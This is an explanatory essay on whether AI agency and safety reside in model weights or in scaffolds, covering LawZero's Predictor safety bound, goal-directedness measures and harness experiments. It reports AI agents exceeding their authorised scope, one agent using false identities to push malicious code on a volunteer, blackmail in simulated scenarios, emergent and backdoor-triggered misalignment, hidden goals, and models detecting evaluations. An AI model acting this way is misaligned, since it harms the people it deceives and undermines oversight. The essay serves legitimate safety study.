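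### The chance of training a dangerous Predictor

LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. The Predictor can estimate whether an action would violate a moral principle, but it has no preference about whether anyone does so. Protection against harm therefore comes from the Guardrail. γ_Q denotes the policy of releasing Q's answers except where the added risk of the harmful event H reaches the threshold α.

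A Predictor that underestimates harm could let dangerous answers through. To define a dangerous Predictor, Bengio and colleagues compare a whole deployment under this policy with one in which the system never answers:

a_H(Q) = logit Pₙ(H | deploy γ_Q) − logit Pₙ(H | never answer).

As in the rule for single answers, a negative value counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a_H(Q) exceeds a limit, A_safe, that the designers choose. The probabilities come from the posterior Pₙ rather than from the Predictor being tested, because a Predictor that underestimated harm would otherwise pass. But the posterior can be wrong too, so a Predictor could count as safe and still cause H if the data gave no sign of some hazard.

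The theorem limits the probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor at any step t:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell and C_bad are both defined using loss bands, which are groups of networks with nearly the same score on J. Most randomly initialised networks predict badly, so comparing a trained network with equally accurate random ones is more informative. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any band before training. C_bad is the most by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability that the trained network is dangerous would be at most one in a million, but if C_bad were a billion, the bound would be 1 and would rule out nothing.

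The proof takes a few lines. Write νₜ for the probabilities of the different networks that training might have produced by step t. In each band B, the dangerous fraction after training is at most C_bad times the fraction before, which is at most R_shell. Averaging over the bands gives

νₜ(dangerous) = Σ νₜ(dangerous | B) νₜ(B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell × Σ νₜ(B) = C_bad × R_shell,

since the probabilities of the bands add up to 1. The researchers themselves describe the result as algebraic once one accepts that training has a limited effect within each band. What matters is whether the two numbers are small, and for that they offer arguments instead of a proof.

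#### Why dangerous networks might be rare

Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mental-health chatbot whose replies a Predictor must approve. The harm is severe damage to the mental health of people who were previously well. Suppose that causing it requires the Predictor to wrongly approve 100 bad replies to each of 100 users, and that 1 percent of the networks in a loss band would make any given one of these errors. If the errors were independent, the fraction of networks making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues warn that the 1 percent is only illustrative and that the theorem does not require the errors to be independent.

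Assuming that a network's errors are independent is unreliable here, because they often have a common cause. If one network in a million, in some loss band, classified all gradual influence as harmless, that single error would lead it to approve all 10,000 replies, so R_shell would be at least one in a million.

In his 2025 talk, Bengio made a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random play wins with probability 10 to the power −200. But a trained Go program does not need to get lucky 100 separate times, because it finds the good moves with one learned method. Bengio could reply that the program learns this method because its training rewards winning, while the Predictor's training does not reward harm. This is a good reason to expect that training will not select for harmful patterns, but it does not show that they are as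 rare as the multiplication suggests.

An appendix to the 2026 paper replaces the multiplication with geometry. It treats a network's errors as a direction in a space with d dimensions, one for each independent way of being wrong, and supposes that harm requires an unusually large share, v, of the error to fall in m particular dimensions. If all directions are equally likely, the average share is m/d, and for any v above that average the chance of reaching v is at most

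exp[−(d/2) × D(v ‖ m/d)],

where D(a ‖ b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far a is from b. With a million dimensions, 10,000 of them harmful, the average share is 1 percent, and the chance of a 5 percent share is below 10 to the power −8,900. The paper's full bound then allows for uneven initialisation, for the number of different patterns that would cause harm, and for any accidental tendency of training to favour them.

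These tiny numbers depend on the errors having no preferred direction. A neural network usually has many flat directions, in which its behaviour can change with little effect on its score. If harmful errors lay mostly along these, a 5 percent share might be common, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such errors can then stop being rare. As one safeguard, they require harm estimates to make up a non-negligible share of the training queries. If only one query in a million concerned harm, a network could get all of those wrong and still score well. Giving such queries more weight makes training more sensitive to these errors, though it does not guarantee that every dangerous combination changes the score much.

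#### A goal-seeking process inside the network

Training rewards outputs, and a network could produce accurate outputs through an internal process that pursues its own goal. Researchers call such a process an inner optimizer. It might predict honestly throughout training and then give false estimates of harm after release. Training without rewards for consequences would not encourage this, but it would not penalise it either if the network's answers during training matched those of an honest network.

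Bengio and colleagues reply that the theorem covers any cause of dangerous errors, including an inner optimizer. Such an optimizer would still have to get a coordinated pattern of errors past the Guardrail to do serious harm, and they expect few networks in a band to have such a pattern. They add that the optimizer's goal might show up in the Explainer's hypotheses, and that the Predictor keeps no memory between queries. This last protection depends partly on the scaffold, because the context for a harm estimate may include earlier queries.

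The argument depends on how much extra structure a harmful goal requires. The network would need the goal, a way to detect when to deviate, and false estimates that are consistent with each other, and none of these improves its predictions. But a network that predicts people well must already model how they plan and deceive, and it might need only a small change to use that ability itself. Training for accuracy builds the ability, so it could raise the fraction of networks that are dangerous without rewarding any consequence. Bengio and colleagues recognise that ordinary features such as capability could make training more likely to produce dangerous networks, but they expect the effect to be accidental and limited.

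They also give a simpler argument that does not need C_bad to be small. With unlimited training, Q approaches the posterior, so the guarded system comes to behave like one that uses the posterior. This argument relies on the convergence assumption and on a further assumption that the posterior's own Guardrail is adequate over a whole deployment. It gives no assurance about a network at any particular stage of training, which the theorem was meant to provide.

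### The lack of a full test

LawZero announced the result as a mathematical argument that, "under clearly stated conditions", the chance of training a dangerous system is extremely small. The paper's conclusion is more cautious. It calls the smallness of R_shell a conjecture that nobody has yet formally established for specific scenarios, and notes that neither R_shell nor C_bad can be computed directly in practice.

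To look for counterexamples, the researchers propose that developers train many networks, group them by loss and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none would not confirm it, since the search might have missed them. Developers could also build artificial sets of "dangerous" networks and test whether the signals that guide training, such as gradients, can distinguish them from other networks. If so, C_bad might be large.

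In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the Scientist AI as work in progress, with separate tests of each component. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine feature dated November 2026, still describes the system as being built. A full test would be demanding because the design requires training the Predictor from random weights. Bengio and colleagues suggest a less demanding experiment, in which developers continue training an existing language model with contextualized data and the new objective. An improvement in honesty would be evidence for the method. But that model would already have learned to imitate people, so the experiment could not show whether a Predictor trained from scratch avoids acquiring goals.

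### What the formal claims describe

The case for non-agentic weights combines claims about several different things. The table lists the main ones.

| Claim | What it describes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The posterior is unchanged by reshuffles of the future | The ideal target | Proved |
| No signal rewards the effects of answers | The training process | Required of developers |
| Training treats a Predictor and its reshuffled version alike | The training process | Required; hard to verify |
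| Q approaches the posterior | Training and the queries people ask | Assumed |
| Dangerous Predictors are rare in every loss band | Random networks behind a given Guardrail | Argued |
| Training does not greatly increase their share | The training process and the same Guardrail | Argued |
| The chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most C_bad × R_shell | Possible results of training behind that Guardrail | Proved, if training's effect within each band is limited |

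Consequence-invariant training is a way of producing weights, not a property of the weights themselves. If a training run that rewarded consequences happened to produce the same weights as one that did not, the two networks would behave identically. The training method can still be good evidence about how a network is likely to behave.

The symmetry of the answers is a better candidate. It is a property of the function from inputs to outputs, which the weights determine, and it is defined whether the network is answering a journalist or running a trading program. It still depends on a choice of prior and on which facts count as past. More importantly, Bengio and colleagues claim exact symmetry only for the ideal Predictor. For a real one, they claim that training should not favour departures from symmetry in any particular direction.

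"Dangerous" describes weights only in combination with a system, because the definition depends on the harm, the limit A_safe, the Guardrail's threshold and what happens when people receive the answers. If the designers set the threshold α to zero, the Scaffold withholds every answer, since the added risk is never below zero. No Predictor then counts as dangerous, even one with a harmful goal. If the designers raise the threshold, the same weights may count as dangerous.

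A network could also be dangerous without being agentic, for example if a gap in its data made it fail to detect gradual manipulation, and a network with a harmful goal could be too inept to count as dangerous. A small bound on dangerous Predictors would be valuable for safety whether or not the danger came from a goal. It would be indirect evidence for the weights claim, because it would limit how often a learned goal could get serious harm past that Guardrail.

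The claims also do not cover every learned weight in the Scientist AI. In the 2026 paper, Q can be either the neural network's own estimate or an average over hypotheses that the Explainer generates. The average depends on a second set of trained weights and on the code that runs the two together. LawZero relies on the Predictor to catch misleading hypotheses, but the average can also be misleading because the Explainer left hypotheses out. If a drug could damage the liver in three ways and the Explainer proposed only the least likely one, the average could understate the risk even if the Predictor judged that hypothesis perfectly. Under the formal argument, this would be an error in Q, even though the network that estimates probabilities had made no mistake.

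## The view that agency depends on where the boundary is drawn

Since Q may or may not include the Explainer, even "the Predictor" has more than one possible boundary. Some researchers think this is true of every candidate for agency, and that we can't say whether something is an agent until we specify what separates it from its surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue for this view in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, from the standpoint of reinforcement learning, where designers have to decide where the agent stops and its environment begins.

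### Four conditions for agency

Abel and colleagues describe agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They adopt four conditions for agency, largely from earlier work in philosophy and cognitive science. An agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that judging whether a system meets these conditions requires further choices, which together they call a reference frame.

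The most obvious choice is where to draw the boundary between the agent and the world. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick may count as part of the person holding it or as part of the world, depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program, the agent may be the whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the agent's best policy (rule for choosing actions) can depend on where the boundary is drawn.

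The source of an action also depends on how one describes the situation. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall moves, but the energy came from the ball and its operator. Researchers make this idea precise by building a causal model, and the source they identify can change with the variables they include. In the train-ticket example, the network would look like the source if the causal model contained only its output and the purchase. If the causal model also included the user's request, the purchase would trace back to the user.

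Goals are harder to identify, because every behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees might have that as its goal, and a rock might have the goal of rolling downhill. Researchers who try to infer goals from behaviour face the same problem, since a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with anything a system does. They need another principle to exclude such cases. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed attributing goals to a system when doing so helps predict its behaviour.

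Whether a system adapts depends on what kind of change counts. A trained network adapts in the sense that it gives different outputs for different inputs, but not in the sense of changing the function from inputs to outputs, which stays fixed.

Abel and colleagues call their argument purely philosophical. They do not define a reference frame mathematically or give a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They anticipate the objection that moving the boundary changes the subject, and so naturally changes the answer, and they reply that the other three conditions for agency would still depend on a frame. The condition about goals matters most for the claim about weights, because people who agree to discuss the weights alone still need a way to tell a real goal from a description that happens to fit.

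### A causal test

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is usually on the right, so the mouse heads right. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will head left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it will not adapt if the pipe becomes wider.

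To run the test, researchers first list the relevant variables, such as the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each variable they need a mechanism, which describes how it responds to its causes. The slipperiness of the ice is one mechanism and the mouse's decision rule is another. The researchers then change the mechanisms one at a time and record which others respond. A variable counts as a decision if its mechanism responds to a change in the mechanism of some later outcome, but stops responding once the variable can no longer affect anything.

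That last requirement seems to exclude ordinary forecasting. If the climate became drier, a retrained weather model would give different forecasts, but it would do so even if nobody read them. The conclusion changes if the researchers include the model's training score as a variable. Kenton and colleagues analyse a common reinforcement learning design in which a "critic" predicts how much reward each action would bring and an "actor" uses those predictions to choose actions. Training adjusts the critic's predictions to match the rewards received, and Kenton and colleagues classify the critic as an agent whose goal is accuracy.

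By the same reasoning, any predictor considered together with its training counts as an agent in a weak sense, because a different scoring rule would have produced a different predictor. How the predictions can affect the score matters more for safety. The critic's predictions influence the actor, whose actions influence the rewards that determine the critic's score. The critic could therefore improve its score by changing the world. LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this.

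The test also implies that weights are generally not an agent after training. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will not adapt, so it is not an agent on its own. But its designers would have built it differently had they known, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reinforcement learning. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces generally is not, because it no longer changes.

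Frozen weights may still be harmful. Kenton and colleagues say that finding goal-directed behaviour often requires including the process that created the system, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it. The model that learned to understate side effects because raters liked reassuring answers may keep that slant whatever happens to patients now, so a test of the frozen weights could miss it. With training inside the boundary, the slant is easier to recognise as goal-directed, because raters who preferred alarming answers would have produced the opposite slant. A frozen language model may also respond to a change described in its prompt, in which case the weights could pass the test without retraining.

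### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the causal test depends on which variables researchers label as mechanisms. In the mouse example, the test finds an agent only when the labels are included, although the causal model is essentially the same without them. Their alternative builds on Dennett's idea and measures how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by supposing that it has a certain goal. It gives a number instead of a yes or no and doesn't need the labels.

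The inputs are the system's possible outputs, the information it has when it chooses among them, and a goal, which can be a specific one or a range of candidates. Researchers also need to be able to try out different behaviours in the system's environment. For a single choice among k options, the score is

max over β of E[ln π_β(d | s)] + ln k,

where s is the situation, d is the option chosen and E is the average over the system's actual behaviour. The model π_β gives each option a probability proportional to exp(β × expected value of d in s). When β is zero it chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. The researchers use the β that best predicts the system's behaviour, and adding ln k measures the improvement over random guessing.

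For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best model also does so 80 percent of the time, and the score is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + ln 2 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The score is always zero for an outcome that the system cannot affect.

In a small simulation, MacDermott and colleagues scored a program as it moved across a grid toward a goal region. When they enlarged the region from one square to four, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More ways of moving succeed when the goal is easy, so success is weaker evidence that the program was aiming at it. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues describe the behavioural sign of intention as reliably producing an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach.

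### A predictor alone and in a loop

The copper-price model shows how the score depends on the boundary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the price rises in half of all hours and falls in the other half. The news always determines which, and the model's forecast is correct 80 percent of the time. A trading firm's code buys when the model forecasts a rise and sells when it forecasts a fall. The firm gains a dollar when the forecast is right and loses a dollar when it is wrong, and it is too small to affect the price.

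| Inside the boundary | Use of the forecasts | Output | Possible goal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None | Forecast | High copper price | 0 |
| Model | None | Forecast | Accuracy | 0.19 |
| Model and trading code | Trading | Order | Profit | 0.19 |
| Model | Trading | Forecast | Profit | 0.19 |

The bare model scores zero for the copper price because its forecasts cannot affect it. It would also score zero for profit if nobody traded on its forecasts. Once the firm connects its code to the model, the two together score 0.19 for profit, as expected of a system built to make money.

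The last row is less expected because the model now scores 0.19 for profit, even though the boundary is around the model alone and its weights and forecasts are the same. Accurate forecasts are now profitable, so assuming that the model aims at profit predicts its forecasts just as well as assuming that it aims at accuracy, and the score cannot show which aim explains them.

An experiment similar to the causal test could distinguish a model that only forecasts from one that uses its forecasts to make money. The firm reverses its code so that a forecast of a rise triggers a sale, and states this in the model's prompt. A model that only forecasts would give the same answers as before, and the firm would lose money. A model that was trying to make money would start forecasting falls when it expected rises. Someone would have to check whether the forecasts changed, because recalculating the score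 would not reveal the difference. MacDermott and colleagues count reliably failing at a goal as equal to reliably achieving it. They suggest that interventions of this kind might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour in familiar conditions.

If the boundary is drawn around the weights, the claim that non-agency belongs to them can be tested by checking whether the model's answer to a question stays the same when only the use of the answer changes. The test works best when the answer cannot affect the facts, as when a firm too small to move the copper price asks for a forecast of it. If the firm were large enough to move the price, an honest forecast might have to change depending on how the firm used it. Passing the test would not be conclusive, because Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that some models can detect an evaluation and adjust their behaviour.

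### Predictors and the characters they produce

Language models have another possible boundary, between the network that produces a text and the characters in it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example in which a model trained only to predict text continues a story. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and the model has David write a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network has to represent David's ambition, but that is no reason to think the network wants the job.

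*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) compares a chatbot to a player in a game of twenty questions who never settles on a secret object. Each answer rules out some objects, but several remain possible until the end. The network likewise keeps many roles available, and the conversation narrows them down. Rerunning the last step of the game could produce a different object that also fits all the earlier answers, so it would be a mistake to say the model had one particular object in mind. It may also be a mistake to attribute to the model a goal that appears in its text.

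Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, say that others had the idea before them, including the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022. They apply it to chatbots that have been further trained to be helpful, and say this training mainly refines one character, which they call the Assistant. They think it reasonable to attribute goals to the Assistant, even if it is doubtful to attribute them to the network that produces it.

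Some of their evidence comes from training that had surprising side effects. When researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, it also began to express a desire to harm people. This did not happen when the training requests asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious, while someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. Training therefore pushed the model toward a different kind of character in each case.

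In another example, researchers wrote the start of a Claude model's private reasoning, which mentioned not revealing a secret goal. The model continued with a plan to hide its goal of making paperclips, a common goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that training had encouraged this goal, and think the model took it from those stories. If so, the weights produced goal-directed text without having that goal.

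It is an open question whether all of a chatbot's goals belong to its characters. Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views. In one, the network is an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. In the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant as a simulation, and its only purpose is to do so accurately. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a shorter post on the same work, also raises the question of whether later training gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text.

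Distinguishing the network's goals from the Assistant's gives little protection once the Assistant can act. In one simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit, and it colluded with other sellers to fix prices and lied in negotiations. Real customers would have paid the higher prices whether the goal belonged to the network or to the Assistant. Where the goal is located does affect how to look for it, because Marks and colleagues expect a character's traits to be easier to study and change than goals unlike anything in human writing.

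### Justifying the boundary

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that if agency is frame-dependent, it is a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes instead that genuine agency requires the highest of three classes of information processing. But this proposal still needs a boundary, because it describes systems that take in external information and link it to internal states.

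A result can also depend on a frame and still be objective. A seated train passenger is moving at zero kilometres an hour relative to the carriage and perhaps 200 relative to the track, and anyone can check both figures. Likewise, two researchers who agree on the boundary, the outputs and the possible goal will calculate the same score for the copper model. But physics has a rule for converting speeds between frames, and Abel and colleagues offer no such rule for agency. Someone who has shown that the weights do not pursue profit therefore cannot infer whether the weights and trading code together pursue it.

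Parts that are not agents on their own can count as an agent when the boundary is drawn around them together. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives three conditions for what it calls functional agency, two of which are generating actions toward an objective and representing how actions lead to outcomes. In the sales-email example, the predictor and the program meet both of these conditions only when combined.

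This creates a problem for anyone writing a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. If the verdict depends on the boundary, the writer has to justify the boundary too, and a developer could choose one that hides the danger. Kenton and colleagues found a case where a modelling choice reversed the verdict even though nobody meant to hide anything. An earlier proposal aimed to stop a recommendation system from pushing users toward extreme views. The system would maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Its proposers drew a causal diagram and concluded that the system had no incentive to change those opinions.

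Kenton and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on how developers built the user model, which the diagram left out. Developers often train such models on past clicks, which reflect how people's opinions shifted after seeing recommendations. The system would then adapt to the way it influences people, and that influence would be goal-directed by the causal test. If developers built the user model differently, the original conclusion could still hold.

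The literature contains only partial answers to this problem. Abel and colleagues suggest that researchers could use Dennett's criterion to choose frames, favouring those that best predict or explain behaviour. This may suit science better than safety, since the frame that best predicts a system's ordinary behaviour might leave out the one unusual outcome that matters. Kenton and colleagues advise including the parts of the world that people are concerned about, and using only variables that someone can clearly measure and change. For a safety case, this suggests starting with the harm and including everything through which the system could cause it. MacDermott and colleagues add that a low score may only mean that researchers measured the wrong variables, so it is weak evidence that a system has no goals.

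Bengio and colleagues deal with part of the problem by stating where they draw the boundary. Their formal argument covers a single Predictor behind its Guardrail, and they leave to future work whether the guarantee still holds when several Predictors interact. A bank that used one Predictor to propose loan limits and another to check them would therefore need a further argument that the two are safe together, even if each was safe on its own.

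## What changes with the scaffold and what travels with the weights

Wherever someone draws the boundary, experiments can show how much a system's behaviour depends on the weights and how much on the scaffold. Researchers can test the scaffold's effect by running the same weights in different scaffolds, and the weights' effect by running different weights in the same scaffold. They have made both comparisons many times, at first mainly to find out which AI agents work best and more recently which are safest.

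### The same weights in different scaffolds

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore and work out the rules and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports that Astra's best score was 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter harness.

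Those two scores come from different reasoning effort settings, which control how much the model reasons privately before it acts. The full results allow a fairer comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

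The Provider Adapter harness added 36 points at maximum effort and more than 80 at low effort. Neither harness contained any knowledge of how to win the games, but they handled memory differently. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next, and when a conversation grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary.

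OpenAI had already found a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent when the harness kept its reasoning and summarised old material. The official harness had deleted the reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and some brief notes. When the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest moves too. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra also suggest a similar effect.

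OpenAI also trains its models with their private reasoning kept in the conversation, so the better harness matched the conditions of training. Part of the scaffold's apparent effect therefore comes from how well it suits the weights. Someone who tested Astra only at low effort in the Standard harness would have badly underestimated how well the same weights could pursue a goal elsewhere.

ARC Prize tried a third harness, which let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. Because the weights produced part of the scaffold, it is harder to say which of the two solved the maze.

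Games that depend heavily on memory may exaggerate the importance of the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, including both writers of the essay arguing that safety is not a model property, offers a broader comparison. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs. On some benchmarks they compared a scaffold built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on fixing bugs in real software. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites later results from the same leaderboard, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68 to 34 percent when moved from a specialised software scaffold to the general one, and OpenAI's o4-mini fell by nearly 48 points.

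No scaffold was best for every model. On a test of web browsing, Claude models did better with the BrowserUse scaffold, while OpenAI's did better with SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also found that contradictory instructions affected some scores. One benchmark's instructions were to leave the answer blank if the model could not find the information, while the scaffold's were to write something and set a separate field to "false". Some models explained in the answer space why they had no answer, and the benchmark marked the explanation wrong.

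Scaffolds can also change whether a model refuses a harmful request. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compares models on their own and inside five harnesses for scientific research. One harness raised a model's rate of harmful compliance by 70 percentage points, to 72 percent. Under an automated attack that adapts to the model's replies, GPT-5.5 complied with 2 percent of harmful requests on its own and with 38 to 60 percent inside the harnesses. With other combinations of model and harness, safety changed little or improved. Refusal is a trained tendency, so it is in the weights, but these results show that it may not appear when the same weights are used in a new scaffold.

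### A video predictor used for planning

All of these models had learned to follow instructions or use tools before testing. V-JEPA 2, from Meta, is closer to a pure predictor. It is trained to predict an abstract description of the hidden parts of a video. According to *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of internet video and reached 77.3 percent accuracy on a test of recognising movements. It also scored 39.7 on a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, which measures how often the correct action is among the model's five best guesses.

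A second stage of training, which used fewer than 62 hours of robot video and no labels or rewards, produced a version that predicts how a scene will change after a given movement of a robot arm. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes using this version to control real robot arms, which grasped and moved objects in new environments. People supplied the subgoals, such as a target position for an object. In this kind of planning, code runs the model on possible movements and selects the one whose predicted result is closest to the subgoal.

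The robot system pursued goals by acting on the world, although neither stage of training had rewarded the network for achieving anything. LawZero would call this explicit agency. The robot is the clearest available example of a goal-directed system built around a model that had only learned to predict.

The comparison is imperfect because the second stage changed the weights. The original video model had not learned what a robot's commands do, and code alone could not have supplied that knowledge. Success at planning is also not a test of whether the predictions favour some outcomes over others. A bias that made the robot drop objects would probably be noticed quickly, but one that did not affect the task might be missed. People would also read a Scientist AI's predictions and react to them, while nothing around a robot arm reacts to predictions in this way.

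### Different weights in the same scaffold

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It had given the agents access to the open internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber requests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs went outside the test and acted against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used false identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

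AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The models had different numbers of runs, and both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the share of runs affected is a better comparison than the number of actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
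| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The weights probably account for some of this difference, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. One agent also left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so earlier runs influenced later ones. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution. If one model received those prompts more often than another, they would distort the comparison, although AISI also saw the behaviour in runs with correct prompts.

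AISI gave the agents their goal, which was to solve the challenge. Nobody told them to deceive anyone, and AISI attributes the deception to persistence at the assigned task. So the runs show that models differ in the means they use, but not that any model had a goal of its own. The means also depended on the scaffold. AISI now plans finer controls on internet access, as well as monitoring that can stop an agent during a run. Either could have prevented a model with the same weights from reaching the volunteer.

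OpenAI has reported figures for both a change of model and a change of scaffold. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models exceed their authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. It states that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) cites a preliminary OpenAI result from an evaluation built after the same incident. In that evaluation, the harness and system prompt (standing instructions to the model) from OpenAI's products reduced the tendency to attack unauthorised targets more than a hundredfold, compared with a research setup.

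A hundredfold reduction from 48 percent would leave less than half a percent, so on OpenAI's figures either new weights or a new scaffold could remove almost all of the measured behaviour. These figures are a developer's claims about its own products. A score of zero is also limited evidence, because a model that stays within scope in all of 100 independent runs could still have a true failure rate of about 3 percent.

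An agent that cannot complete a task may also fail to do the harmful part, so a less skilled model may look safer. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) controls for this by pairing each risky task with a harmless one that requires the same skills. In the same harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol each completed 97.2 percent of the harmless tasks, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points, a gap too large for competence to explain.

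Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested 16 models from several developers in the same simulated scenarios. The models acted as agents in fictional companies and faced obstacles such as a plan to replace them or a conflict with their assigned goal. In the best-known scenario, where the models had an opportunity for blackmail, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used it in 96 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. Anthropic's summary, reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), attributes the behaviour to deliberate strategic reasoning and adds that Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

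Harmful behaviour in models from every major developer tested could mean that they all learned something similar in training. It could also mean that the scenarios strongly suggested blackmail, so any model good at continuing a story would produce it. An experiment with many models and a small set of scenarios cannot easily separate these explanations. Differences between models in the same scenario are better evidence about the weights than the high average rate of harmful behaviour.

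Emergent misalignment provides stronger evidence, because researchers changed the weights and knew exactly what they had changed. In the insecure-code experiment described earlier, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden flaws. They then asked the trained model and the original the same questions, in the same way, about matters unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20 percent of the time, such as praise for AI control over humans, while the original gave none. Since only the weights differed, the difference in answers must have come from them.

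Another version learned to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt, and its misaligned answers to other questions also appeared mainly with the trigger. A tendency can therefore be in the weights without showing up in responses to most prompts. Someone who tested that model in a dozen scaffolds without the trigger would have found almost nothing wrong.

### Planning inside the network

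The robot arm's plans came from code that searched through possible movements, and removing that code would have stopped the planning. Chess programs traditionally divide the work similarly, with a search program exploring moves and a network judging positions. But a network can also learn to look ahead without a search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, with the program's search switched off.

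The researchers altered the network's internal values for one square at a time and measured the effect on its choice of move. In some positions, squares that would matter only later in the game had an unusually large effect. The researchers also found parts of the network that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. They then trained a simple program to read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal values. It was right 92 percent of the time in positions where the network favored a single line of play.

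Language models plan ahead too, at least within a short text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku as it wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. Before the line began, the network represented words that could end it, including "rabbit". When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in another rhyme. When they inserted a different word, the model often wrote a line leading up to that word.

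These findings mean that a model may still plan when its scaffold has no search and no loop. They also suggest that training for accurate prediction could produce look-ahead by itself. Poets often choose a rhyme before writing the words that lead to it, so a network that represents the likely rhyme early can predict those words better. A network can also better predict a strong chess player's moves by working out what the player is planning.

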